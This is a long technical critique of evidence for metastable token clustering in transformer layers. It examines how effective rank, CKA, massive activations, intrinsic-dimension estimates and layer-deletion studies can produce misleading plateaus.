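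*Part 1* attributes the falls to the complex eigenvalues of these maps, which it equates with rotation and then with repulsion. That can't be the whole explanation, because a rotation that turns all tokens together leaves every similarity unchanged. Untrained ALBERT's single value matrix should also have mostly complex eigenvalues, as large random matrices do, yet the model's energy rises steadily at low β.

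### Does a wider model collapse faster?

*Part 1* also says that Theorem 6.1 in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* predicts faster convergence in higher dimensions. It claims that ALBERT falsifies this prediction, because ALBERT-xlarge, with 2,048 dimensions, collapses more slowly than ALBERT-base, with 768.

Geshkovski and colleagues describe Theorem 6.1 as a result about where tokens end up, not how fast they get there. The exponential rate comes from Theorem 6.3. Both theorems concern the idealised model. The two ALBERT models also differ in learned weights and trained depth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

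*Part 1* proposes using the spectral radius of the value matrix (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues), instead of dimension, to predict the speed of collapse. A smaller radius should go with a slower collapse. The average radius is about 3.21 in GPT-2 medium and 1.38 in GPT-2 large, and for ALBERT-xlarge the radius implies a collapse at around iteration 75. The idea is plausible because a larger value matrix makes each attention update larger. But the effect of an update also depends on the length of the residual stream vector, and the evidence comes from only a handful of models. *Part 1* also notes that the calculation omits the output projection, a matrix that attention applies before adding its result to the stream, and expects the figures to change once it is included.

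### Why do untrained models cluster more?

In both posts, random weights align tokens more than trained weights do. Mass near 1 reaches about 0.75 in untrained GPT-2 large, compared with at most 0.16 in the trained model. Untrained ALBERT-base collapses by about layer 3, while the trained version has hardly any highly similar token pairs after 12 layers. Geshkovski and colleagues had seen something similar in simulations, where clustering with random query, key and value matrices looked much like clustering with identity matrices.

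Tokens can align even in ALBERT with random weights, which is good evidence that alignment alone doesn't show that a model has learned anything. Random weights tend to spread attention almost evenly. Every token then receives nearly the same average, which pulls all tokens in the same direction.

Tokens collapse completely in untrained ALBERT but not in untrained GPT-2. The companion post attributes this difference to GPT-2's use of different weights in each layer, which changes what the tokens move toward from one layer to the next.

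A moving target doesn't by itself keep tokens apart, though. Suppose two tokens of length 1 start at right angles, and each layer adds the same vector of length 1 to both, always at right angles to the original tokens and to every vector added before. After L layers, the similarity between the tokens is L/(L + 1), which is 0.9 after 9 layers and 0.97 after 36. In Fedorov and colleagues' proof for two tokens, merging likewise remains possible when each layer has its own random weights.

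The two untrained models also differ in other ways that could matter more, including the causal mask. If the tokens start at right angles and attend evenly to every token the mask allows, the averages received by tokens 10 and 400 have a cosine similarity of only √(10/400), or about 0.16. Without the mask, the two averages would be identical. Another difference is that GPT-2's residual stream can grow, which makes the directions of its tokens harder to change in later layers.

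Layer-specific weights may still contribute, but the posts can't show this because their two untrained models differ in all these respects. A fairer comparison would be to give every layer of an untrained GPT-2 the same random weights and check whether it then collapses completely.

Untrained GPT-2 large comes closer than most of the trained models to the predicted fast and slow phases. In the companion post's histograms, most pairs of tokens have a similarity above 0.9 by layer 5, and the share of pairs with similarity near 1 then levels off. If most of the aligned tokens form a single group, a share of 0.75 means that the group contains about 87% of all tokens. The share could level off because the remaining tokens join this cluster very slowly, or because the growing residual stream may have slowed all the tokens' movement.

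Both posts conclude that training resists collapse. This describes how the finished models differ from the random ones, but training doesn't seem to change models steadily in one direction. *Yet Another Training Metric 1* measured the interaction energy at the last layer of several Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, during training. The energy was high early on, when the models had learned little more than how often each word occurs and made similar predictions everywhere. It then fell and later rose again.

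Measurements of effective rank agree with this, at least for the start of training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed Pythia and OLMo models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They found three phases of pretraining, beginning with a rapid collapse of the representations. These studies include larger models than the GPT-2 experiments, but they track changes over training, so they can't show whether a model's clusters persist from one layer to the next.

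## Can rank and similarity measures show a plateau where no clusters persist?

Rank and similarity measures can show a plateau where no clusters persist. A single very long vector can hold effective rank and CKA nearly constant, and a short prompt can push CKA close to 1. Small steps between layers can make a steadily changing cloud look static, and once all the tokens have merged, every measure stays flat.

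### One very long vector

In many language models, the first token's residual-stream vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others, which researchers call a massive activation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tracks this vector through six models, from Pythia 410M to LLaMA3 8B, on 7,500 school mathematics problems. The vector's length jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. At the same point, the entropy of the squared singular-value shares drops sharply, then stays low through the middle of the model, a stretch known as the compression valley. Across the models, layer-to-layer changes in the first token's length and in the entropy have a correlation of −0.9.

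The drop follows from the mathematics. The square of the largest singular value, σ₁², is the most that the tokens' squared projections onto any one direction can add up to. Projecting onto the first token's own direction therefore gives a lower bound:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR,

where M is the first token's squared length, R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and α is the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. In a prompt of 450 tokens, a first token only 64 times as long as the others already gives one direction 90% of the squared total, even if no other token points that way.

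Suppose 100 tokens of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, so the effective rank is 100. If one of them grows to length 1,000, the singular values become one 1,000 and ninety-nine 1s. The effective rank drops to about 2.0, or to 1.001 with squared singular values. But the angles between the tokens haven't changed, so mass near 1 is still 0.

The squared version also becomes almost insensitive to the other tokens. If the remaining 99 merged into a single direction, the squared version would fall only from 1.0015 to 1.0010, while the unsquared version would fall from about 2.0 to 1.06.

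To test what causes the compression, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited LLaMA3 8B so that its first feed-forward block no longer added anything to the first token. That token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Other models gave similar results, although some needed edits at several layers. This is strong evidence that the long vector causes the compression.

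How spread out the other tokens are after the edit is harder to tell, because the text gives the entropy in bits while the plots label it as normalised. A value of 0.5 would mean about 1.4 directions if it is in bits, but 10 if it is a fraction of the maximum entropy for 100 tokens.

### A plateau with a beginning and an end

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the onset to a single layer, which is layer 7 in their main example, Qwen3-4B. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block amplifies the first token far more than the rest, and the feed-forward block turns this into a massive activation. Qwen3-4B has no special opening token, so this happens to whatever token comes first. Residual connections then carry the long vector through the following layers with its length and direction almost unchanged.

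The onset may not always be this simple, since Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B develop massive activations in more than one stage. They agree that the position is fixed for each model, whatever the prompt. Towards the end of the model, the other tokens' vectors grow, and the first token's vector goes from more than 1,000 times their length to less than 10 times.

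Effective rank on the raw vectors should therefore fall abruptly, stay low for many layers and then recover. This is the profile one would expect from a metastable state, and it would even begin at the same layer for every prompt, but it does not require clusters.

CKA can show a similar profile. The earlier prompt had two clusters of 50 tokens at right angles. Suppose we add a first token at right angles to both, and it grows from length 1 to length 1,000 while nothing else changes. CKA with the previous layer is then only 0.03, even though the clusters are the same. If 25 tokens from each cluster trade places at the next layer, the clusters are thoroughly mixed, but CKA is 1 to eight decimal places. It would be 0 without the first token, whose inner product with itself is a million, far larger than any other inner product between tokens.

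Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of the first error in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They take two identical clouds of points, move some of the points in one cloud further and further in one direction, and derive the limit that CKA approaches. When only one point moves, this limit is usually close to 0. They also found that moving one vector out of 10,000 in an image classifier lowered CKA drastically, though the vector had to move a long way.

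CKA can also fall when whole clusters move but persist. Davari and colleagues filled two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions with 10,000 random points each and then shifted one cube as a block. No point changed its position relative to others in its own cube, yet CKA quickly fell below 0.2. Their formula gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA falls because the distances between points depend mostly on the width of the cubes at first and mostly on the gap between them later. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that a network can also drive CKA towards 0 by adding unrelated activity in some dimensions while keeping a solution intact in others.

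### Blocks of similar layers in vision networks

This kind of plateau is well studied in image classifiers. A map of CKA between every pair of layers in a large network often shows a bright square, which marks a long run of layers with similar representations. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that the square mostly disappears if one removes the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most, before computing CKA.

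Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then looked for the images responsible for that direction. A small group of images had projections onto it that were orders of magnitude larger than the median, and their vectors were also unusually long. These images shared a simple feature, such as a blue background. A second network with the same architecture but a different random initialization responded to white backgrounds instead.

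When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the largest projections, the block disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. So the block came from a few images that dominated from layer to layer, while the other images did not have similar geometry across those layers.

The block was not necessary for good performance either. Nguyen and colleagues penalised the first principal component during training whenever it explained more than 20% of the variance. This removed the block, and the 164-layer network's accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.4% without the penalty. Davari and colleagues trained a small classifier to produce whatever CKA map they chose, including one in the shape of a Christmas tree. They could make all the layers look similar or all look different. When they used ordinary linear CKA, accuracy fell by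 at most half a percentage point from 85.9%.

These networks classify images, and each point in the cloud is a separate image, so the results don't transfer directly to the tokens of one prompt. Nguyen and colleagues leave language models to future work. But like the dominant images, a language model's first token has an extremely long vector that keeps its direction over many layers.

### Taking the long tokens out

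The simplest remedy is to drop the long tokens from the analysis and recompute every measure, which leaves the paths of the other tokens unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited the model instead. Their edit also stopped attention heads in LLaMA3 8B from concentrating on the first token, which 85–100% of them had done before, and this probably changed how the remaining tokens moved.

An analyst should choose which tokens to drop by the length of their vectors. Nguyen and colleagues chose which images to drop by their projection onto the first principal component, a method that could delete a real cluster. If 90 tokens form one cluster and 10 form another at right angles to it, the 10 lie nine times as far from the average as the 90 do, so dropping the 10% with the largest projections would remove exactly the smaller cluster.

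Another option is to divide every vector by its length. In the example above, this correctly lowers CKA to about 0.001 when 25 tokens are traded from each cluster. It works less well when several long vectors share a direction. Nguyen and colleagues still found some block structure with a cosine-based version of CKA, which ignores length, because the dominant images formed a small group of their own. That group is real, but its persistence is not evidence that the remaining images stay grouped.

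Both remedies discard information. Dropping the first token is awkward because, in the simplest case of the theory of causal attention, all other tokens eventually converge to its direction. Without it, an analyst could see the tokens merge but not what they merge towards. The quantity α would show this, so it is worth reporting for each layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that αR is small compared with M, but that can be true even if every token points the same way. With one token of length 1,000 and 99 of length 1, for example, αR is at most 99 and M is a million.

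### Few tokens in many dimensions

Ordinary CKA can also be high when two layers have nothing in common. Suppose n tokens point in random directions in d dimensions at one layer, and in new, unrelated random directions at the next. Each token's inner product with itself is 1 at both layers, so these n entries match perfectly and add n to the numerator of CKA. The other n(n − 1) entries are positive as often as negative and nearly cancel there. In the denominator they are squared and don't cancel. Their average square is 1/d, which gives

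CKA ≈ n / (n + n(n − 1)/d) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)/d).

For 450 tokens in GPT-2 large, which has 1,280 dimensions, this is 0.74. For a prompt of 23 tokens, it is 0.98. The calculation omits subtracting the average vector; including that step would change n − 1 to about n. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation with n + 1 in that place. All three versions give 0.74 and 0.98.

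| Tokens | 768 dimensions | 1,280 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 450 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

With 23 tokens in 1,280 dimensions, CKA can range only from about 0.98, if the token cloud is completely rearranged, to 1, if it stays the same. The plateau rule in *Part 1* allows CKA to vary over a range of 2% of its mean, so nearly any series would pass.

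Real token clouds usually have a lower baseline, because they don't spread evenly over all their dimensions. The baseline depends on how many directions the cloud effectively uses, and the participation ratio of the squared singular values estimates this number. If 450 tokens use about 20 directions, the baseline is only 0.04. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise finds that CKA's baseline is highest at the layers with the largest effective dimension. The tokens are most scattered at these layers, so the bias tends to be worst where there is least clustering.

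Murphy and colleagues show that ordinary CKA can be misleading in practice. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people who viewed the same pictures. For magnetic recordings, ordinary CKA was just as high after they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. A debiased version of CKA was about 0 both before and after shuffling. For brain scans, the debiased version showed a small similarity before shuffling and none after.

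Debiased CKA leaves out each token's product with itself and adjusts the centring to match. It can range from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for unrelated clouds. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, therefore uses it as the main measure and checks the trends with nearest-neighbour overlap.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They repeatedly shuffle the items at one layer, recompute the score each time, and take a high quantile of the results as a threshold. They then rescale the scores above it so that the threshold becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. With a threshold of 0.74, for example, a CKA of 0.95 would become about 0.81. Nearest-neighbour overlap needs much less correction because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours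 and n items, which is about 0.002 for the single nearest neighbour in a 450-token prompt.

Gröger and colleagues also warn against searching many pairs of layers and reporting the best score, because that score rises with the number of pairs even if no layers are related. Searching a model for its flattest run of layers has a similar problem. A fair test would compare that run with the flattest one the same search finds in shuffled or simulated data.

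The corrections have limits. Shuffling tests only whether two layers are related, and adjacent layers of a transformer always are, because the residual stream carries each vector forward. A score far above the shuffled baseline therefore doesn't show that clusters persist. Debiased CKA can also be too low when an experimenter records only some of a network's features. Under Chun and colleagues' formula, two perfectly aligned systems with 300 intrinsic dimensions would score about 0.40 if the experimenter recorded 200 separate features from each. This matters less for language models, where an experimenter can save every coordinate of a layer.

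Debiasing also doesn't reliably deal with a long vector. In the example with two clusters and a first token of length 1,000, it works only because that token is exactly at right angles to the rest, so its only large entry is its product with itself. Suppose instead that each of the other tokens tilts 2 degrees towards or away from it, at random, and keeps that tilt at the next layer. Debiased CKA would then be about 0.99 even after the clusters had mixed completely. Nguyen and colleagues also used an unbiased estimator and still found blocks.

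Bias often isn't the main problem in larger samples. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compared the 24 layers of Pythia-1.4B with those of another model and found a saturated band from about layer 4 to layer 22. With 16,000 tokens per layer, ordinary and debiased CKA both averaged 0.898 for layers at the same depth. Bias therefore doesn't explain the high values there, which could come from real similarity or a few dominant tokens.

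### Small steps that add up

A series can also be flat because each layer changes the cloud by the same small amount, as in the earlier case of clusters that traded one token each per layer. If a token's vector turns by 10 degrees per layer, always in the same plane, its cosine similarity with its previous-layer vector is always 0.985, but after nine layers it is at right angles to its original direction.

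CKA between neighbouring layers can stay constant while the grouping of tokens changes. If every token turned in the same way, the angles between tokens would stay the same and CKA would remain at 1. But suppose the tokens start in two equal clusters, and a second split would cut each of these clusters in half. If the cloud shifts from the first split to the second by 10 degrees per layer, CKA between neighbouring layers is always cos²(10°), or about 0.97, while CKA between the first layer and the tenth is 0. A 48-layer model could replace its grouping five times in this way with CKA between neighbouring layers staying at 0.97.

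Skip connections make small changes in direction the default. An output at right angles to a token's vector and 18% as long turns the vector by only 10 degrees. In an extreme case, Shi and colleagues found that the direction of the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B barely changes after layer 7.

For the other tokens, the evidence is less direct. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers often have almost no effect, because they attend to the first token and the vector it contributes is close to zero. If they are right, a massive activation could produce a second kind of plateau, in which the other tokens change little from layer to layer because attention hardly moves them. This plateau would remain even after an analyst removed the long token from the data.

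The similarity between neighbouring layers is also a poor measure of how far a cloud has moved. If a vector turns 10 degrees at each layer, always in the same direction within one plane, its similarity with its position nine layers earlier is 0. If each turn is instead at right angles to all previous ones, that similarity is 0.985⁹, or about 0.87.

Comparing all pairs of layers helps distinguish steady drift from an arrangement that persists. On a map of these comparisons, steady drift appears as a bright stripe along the diagonal that fades with distance from it, while a persistent arrangement appears as a bright square. A dominant token also produces a square, so the long vectors have to be removed before the layers are compared.

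Requiring high similarity between distant layers can miss clusters that persist. If three tight clusters keep all their members but two of them drift toward each other, CKA with the first layer falls. The theory predicts this kind of slow drift, so low similarity between distant layers is a reason to check the clusters' members before concluding that the clusters have dissolved.

### Tokens that have already merged

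Mass near 1 and effective rank stay flat once all tokens have merged, as in the untrained ALBERT. CKA, which compares layers, is undefined if the tokens are identical, because subtracting the average vector leaves only zeros and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

In practice, the tokens are usually only nearly identical, and CKA compares the tiny differences that remain. Suppose every layer halves each token's distance from the common average without changing the shape of the token cloud. After ten layers the cloud is about a thousand times smaller, but CKA and nearest-neighbour stability have stayed at 1.

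Eventually the differences become smaller than a computer can represent. In 32-bit floating point, cosine similarities just below 1 differ by steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to an angle of 0.02 degrees. Among tokens closer together than this, rounding determines which is the nearest neighbour. Nearest-neighbour stability could then be close to 0 if the rounding errors vary, or close to 1 if the software always breaks ties in favour of the same token, but neither value would describe a cluster.

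The cut-off in *Part 1*, an effective rank of 2, is meant to exclude such layers. But the post computes this rank on the raw vectors, so a massive activation can trigger the cut-off. In the example with two clusters, a first token of length 1,000 at right angles to both lowers the effective rank to 1.09, so the cut-off discards the layer as collapsed. In a model with a compression valley, the cut-off could remove most of the middle layers, where one would most want to look for clusters.

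The cut-off can also miss tokens that have nearly merged. For example, the 450 tokens described earlier have a pairwise similarity of 0.95 but an unsquared effective rank of about 250.

A better rule would drop unusually long tokens, scale the rest to equal length and check their average similarity directly. But any threshold will also count some clusters that are about to merge as already collapsed. With a threshold of 0.99, two equal clusters 5 degrees apart would count as collapsed, because their average similarity is about 0.998.

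Leaving out the collapsed layers can also hide the clusters merging, which is the remaining evidence needed to show metastability. If a model's clusters last for 20 layers and then merge, a plot that stops at layer 20 looks the same as one for a model whose clusters never merge. It is better to keep the collapsed layers in the plot and label them, so readers can see when the clusters merged without mistaking the flat stretch afterwards for a metastable plateau.

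## Are the middle layers one long intermediate stage?

Many researchers who don't mention metastability have found that the middle layers of a transformer resemble one another. Their results could mean three things. The tokens could stay in one configuration from layer to layer, as the clustering theory predicts. They could drift steadily, in steps that look small between neighbouring layers but add up. Or the layers could all perform a similar function on vectors that keep changing.

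Most of the evidence favours a shared function, possibly combined with drift. There is little sign of a held configuration, but hardly anyone has looked for one in the tokens of a single prompt.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a point cloud is the number of coordinates needed to specify any point in it. This can be far lower than the number of entries in each vector, and it can also be lower than the effective rank, which counts straight directions. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, but its effective rank could be as high as three.

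Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows like r^d, so doubling the number of neighbours means increasing r by a factor of 2^(1/d). This factor is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.035 in twenty. GRIDE, a common estimator, computes the ratio of each point's distances to its 2k-th and k-th nearest neighbours and finds the d that best fits these ratios.

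The intrinsic dimension estimate does not change if the whole cloud of points expands evenly or if points trade places, so an estimate that stays flat across layers is compatible with all three readings.

### A peak that emerges in training

In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of transformers trained on images and protein sequences. They found an early peak, then a valley, and less consistent signs of a second peak. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, extended this work to five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They took 20-token passages from three collections of text and recorded the last token's vector at every layer, for 10,000 passages at a time.

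The estimated dimension was only on the order of ten. In four of the models it began to rise around layer 6 or 7, and the peak was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Pythia had no peak before training, and its peak grew as training went on. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low at every layer. So the peak reflects something the models learned about language. Mass near 1 doesn't support the same conclusion, because it is higher with random weights than with trained ones.

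But the dimension rises to a peak and then falls, rather than staying level. Cheng and colleagues also compared layers directly, with a measure called information imbalance. For each passage, they found its nearest neighbour at one layer and that neighbour's rank at another layer. The imbalance is the average rank, scaled so that 0 means the nearest neighbours match and 1 means the layers are unrelated. They then counted how many consecutive later layers had an imbalance of 0.1 or less.

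This count dips at the peak, so the neighbourhoods in the high-dimensional layers carry over to fewer later layers. That is evidence against a configuration that forms there and persists. The threshold is also fairly loose, since with 10,000 passages, an imbalance of 0.1 allows a passage's nearest neighbour to fall to 500th place on average.

The information in the vectors does seem to last. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors to detect, for example, whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on such tasks reached or nearly reached its maximum during the peak, then stayed fairly constant. Because each layer had its own classifier, the information could have moved to different directions between layers without lowering the accuracy.

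Valeriani and colleagues had instead found the most meaningful representations in the valley. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the methods, because the earlier study averaged over all tokens of a sequence and used nearest neighbours to test for meaning. In both studies each point represents a whole sequence, so neither profile tests the theory's prediction about tokens within a prompt.

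### Later profiles

Later studies also find low dimensions but differ on where the phases begin and end. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives estimates between 5 and 38 for models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the peak lies between about 19 and 22 in all six models tested. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) places the phase boundaries at 25% and 60% of the depth in smaller models and at 30% and 70% in larger ones. It also reports that the dimension in Mistral-7B rises again at the end, from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in layers 30 to 32.

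The layers after the peak may matter more than the peak. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) predicted brain activity from language models' vectors for image captions, and the predictions were best after the high-dimensional phase. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at the layers where effective rank is lowest, which an earlier study had associated with the best representations. It found that these layers represented meaning poorly and that the representation improved as the cloud expanded again. These results suggest that the middle layers do different things at different depths.

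### What the estimates track

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that none of these curves show the true intrinsic dimension. Almost every network layer is a Lipschitz map, which means it can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Such a map can't turn a line into a surface, so the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers. For language models the true dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary produces only separate points.

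This objection is strong against the name but weaker against the pattern. The true dimension describes the cloud at infinitely small distances, whereas the estimators work at the distances between actual points. A ribbon a millimetre wide looks like a line to someone measuring in centimetres. If a layer stretches the ribbon to a hundred times that width, it looks like a surface, although it was always two-dimensional.

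Schulte and Rügamer also examined what drives the intrinsic-dimension estimates in three language models, using 10,000 prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios move towards 1 and the estimate rises. Across layers, the estimates closely follow the entropy of the cloud's eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions. The intrinsic-dimension profile therefore does not independently confirm what effective rank shows.

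They also found that the average cosine similarity between the last tokens of different prompts hardly changes with depth, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Viswanathan and colleagues, in which the similarity between tokens of the same prompt rises over Llama's layers. Similarity across prompts can therefore stay nearly constant while similarity within each prompt changes steadily.

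### A hyperbolicity score of 0.995

The flattest plateau in this literature comes from a study that does use the tokens of a single prompt. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured how closely the distances between tokens resemble distances along the branches of a tree. Their measure, Gromov hyperbolicity, takes four tokens and divides them into two pairs, which is possible in three ways. For each way, one adds up the distances within the two pairs. Then

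δ = (largest sum − second-largest sum) / 2.

In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is 0. Yang and colleagues divide δ by the largest distance in the cloud to make layers comparable.

They applied this to ten models and four sets of prompts, covering mathematics, code, common sense and truthfulness. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median score over the middle layers was 0.995 or 0.996 for every set. At the last layer, the median ranged from 0.549 for mathematics to 0.676 for code. Yang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent many competing relations between tokens, which the last layers compress into a simpler pattern.

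These scores can't be the quantity that the paper defines. The triangle inequality limits δ to half the largest distance, so no score can exceed 0.5. With straight-line distances, which Yang and colleagues use, the limit is about 0.29. The corners of a square reach this limit. If the sides have length 1, the three sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41, and dividing by the largest distance, 1.41, gives 0.29. Every median in the paper's tables is above 0.29, even at the last layer. We can't tell what the plateau means without knowing what the software computed instead.

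The direction of the effect is also suspicious. If the first token has a massive activation, it lies almost equally far from all the other tokens, and the largest distance in the cloud is very large. The score as defined should then be close to 0 in the middle layers rather than close to its maximum.

Even a correctly computed score would distinguish states poorly near its maximum. If the maximum were 1, a middle layer at 0.995 could rise by only 0.005, however much the cloud changed. The measure also makes clusters hard to detect at any value, because δ = 0 both for two tight clusters and for tokens at right angles to one another, which are all equally far apart. The drop at the last layer may reflect a real change in the cloud, but the plateau before it supports none of the three readings.

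### How far a token turns

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) followed individual tokens instead of summarising the cloud of token vectors. They ran about two million tokens of web text through Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model, and measured the angle between each token's vectors at neighbouring layers. The first and last layers turn a typical token's vector by almost 90 degrees. The layers in between turn it by smaller angles that are similar from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues use 0.45 radians, about 26 degrees, as a reference value for these smaller angles.

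Tokens still move in the middle layers. A turn of 26 degrees leaves a token with a similarity of 0.90 to its direction in the previous layer. If each turn were at right angles to all earlier ones, the similarity between the token's directions before and after the 22 middle layers would be 0.90²², or about 0.10, so it would keep almost none of its original direction.

About 0.4% of tokens do stop turning early. The ones Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of their documents, where massive activations usually occur. An analyst would therefore remove these tokens before looking for clusters, even though they are the clearest case of vectors that hold their position.

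The other tokens might still stay in their groups, because if a whole cluster turns together, its members remain close however far they move. Angles measured one token at a time can't rule this out, but they make it unlikely that the middle layers look alike simply because the tokens don't move.

### Why many small refinements?

Liu and colleagues compare three accounts of what the layers do. In the first, each layer builds on the previous one to reach a higher level of abstraction. In the second, the layers are steps along one smooth path, as in the mathematical theory of clustering. In the third, each layer separately approximates the same overall change, and the errors partly cancel when the approximations add up.

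The angles by which layers turn the tokens are evidence against each layer performing a distinct step. Almost no simple tokens finish early, though they should if each layer handled its own level of abstraction. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer also turns the tokens less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If the steps were distinct, a deeper model should instead keep the early ones and add new ones at the end.

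Liu and colleagues measured the angle between one layer's update and the next to test whether the layers follow a smooth path or act as a committee. On a smooth path, neighbouring updates should point in similar directions. The angles were large, so neighbouring updates are only weakly related.

Weakly related updates can still add up to a steady drift. Suppose every update has length 1, and 4% of its squared length lies along one shared direction. Neighbouring updates are then about 88 degrees apart, so they look unrelated. But over 22 layers the shared parts add up to a length of 4.4, while the unrelated parts, which partly cancel, add up to about 4.6. The committee account requires this shared part, because otherwise the layers would have nothing in common to average.

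The other argument concerns the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Each of the ℓ layers contributes an error of order 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, they add up to an error of order 1/√ℓ. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should shrink like 1/ℓ. Liu and colleagues fitted 203 results from the Chinchilla language models, which vary widely in size, and found that this part shrinks like 1/ℓ^1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the exponent.

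They then trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer teacher network. When the teacher had independent weights in every layer, the exponent was close to 1. When all its layers shared weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent approached 3 once training had converged. Language models are much closer to the first case.

This argument has a gap. With a smooth teacher, the exponent was also near 1 early in training, and it rose very slowly when the teacher's predictions were sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues set this case aside because they are interested in fully trained models, but real language models may never train long enough to get past this stage. The small networks also have no attention, so they can't show whether tokens cluster. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

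If the committee account is right, it counts against the idealised theory, which assumes a smooth flow with the same weights at every layer. Independent layers are closer to Fedorov and colleagues' model with random value matrices, where simulations showed no metastable clusters.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, or swapped the order of two neighbouring layers. The models still made 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic and changes near the end did some harm, but changes to the middle layers did little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial and that removing any other caused a barely perceptible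 loss.

All three readings can explain why deleting a layer does so little harm. If the tokens hold a configuration, removing a layer hardly changes it. If they drift, they lose one small step out of many. If the layers share a function, the remaining layers still perform most of it.

Lad and colleagues found that swapping two middle layers does less harm than deleting one. The middle layers therefore contribute something, but their order matters less than what they contribute. Suppose layer A adds a vector a to a token's vector and layer B adds a vector b. If neither layer's output depends much on what the other has just added, the sum is nearly the same in either order. The token's vector still moves at both layers, so two layers can be swappable even if the vector doesn't stay in place. The swapping result fits well with the idea that the middle layers share a function, although layers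 with unrelated functions could be just as easy to swap.

These experiments measure the model's predictions, not the positions of its tokens. Quite different arrangements can lead to the same top prediction, so an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the tokens returned to their groups.

### Four stages instead of one

Lad and colleagues don't conclude that the middle is uniform. They propose four stages, with approximate boundaries that may overlap within a layer:

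1. In the early layers, attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the model joins pieces of words into whole words and names.
2. Up to about the midpoint, it builds features that represent meaning. A simple classifier that judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences does best around the middle, although its accuracy is only around 60%, where guessing would give 50%.
3. From about the midpoint, it turns these features into predictions. Lad and colleagues converted each layer's vectors directly into next-word probabilities, and found that these start to concentrate on fewer words at this depth. Neurons that promote particular words also become common.
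4. In the last layers, neurons that suppress particular words take over and sharpen the prediction.

The robust middle layers therefore span two of the proposed stages. The model's answer begins to settle at the boundary between these stages, but the angles between layers show no comparable break there. Lad and colleagues also used CKA to find blocks of similar layers, which they took as support for the stages, but a few dominant vectors can also produce such blocks.

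Stages and committees are compatible if, as Liu and colleagues suggest, layers form groups that each share a task, with different groups doing different tasks. In Pythia-12b, they corrupted the words "The Space Needle" in a prompt about the tower's location, restored one internal vector at a time, and recorded which restorations let the model name Seattle again. Two groups of layers mattered, an earlier one that seemed to retrieve facts about the tower and a later one that seemed to extract the city. This is only one illustrative prompt, but it suggests that the middle layers may do at least two jobs.

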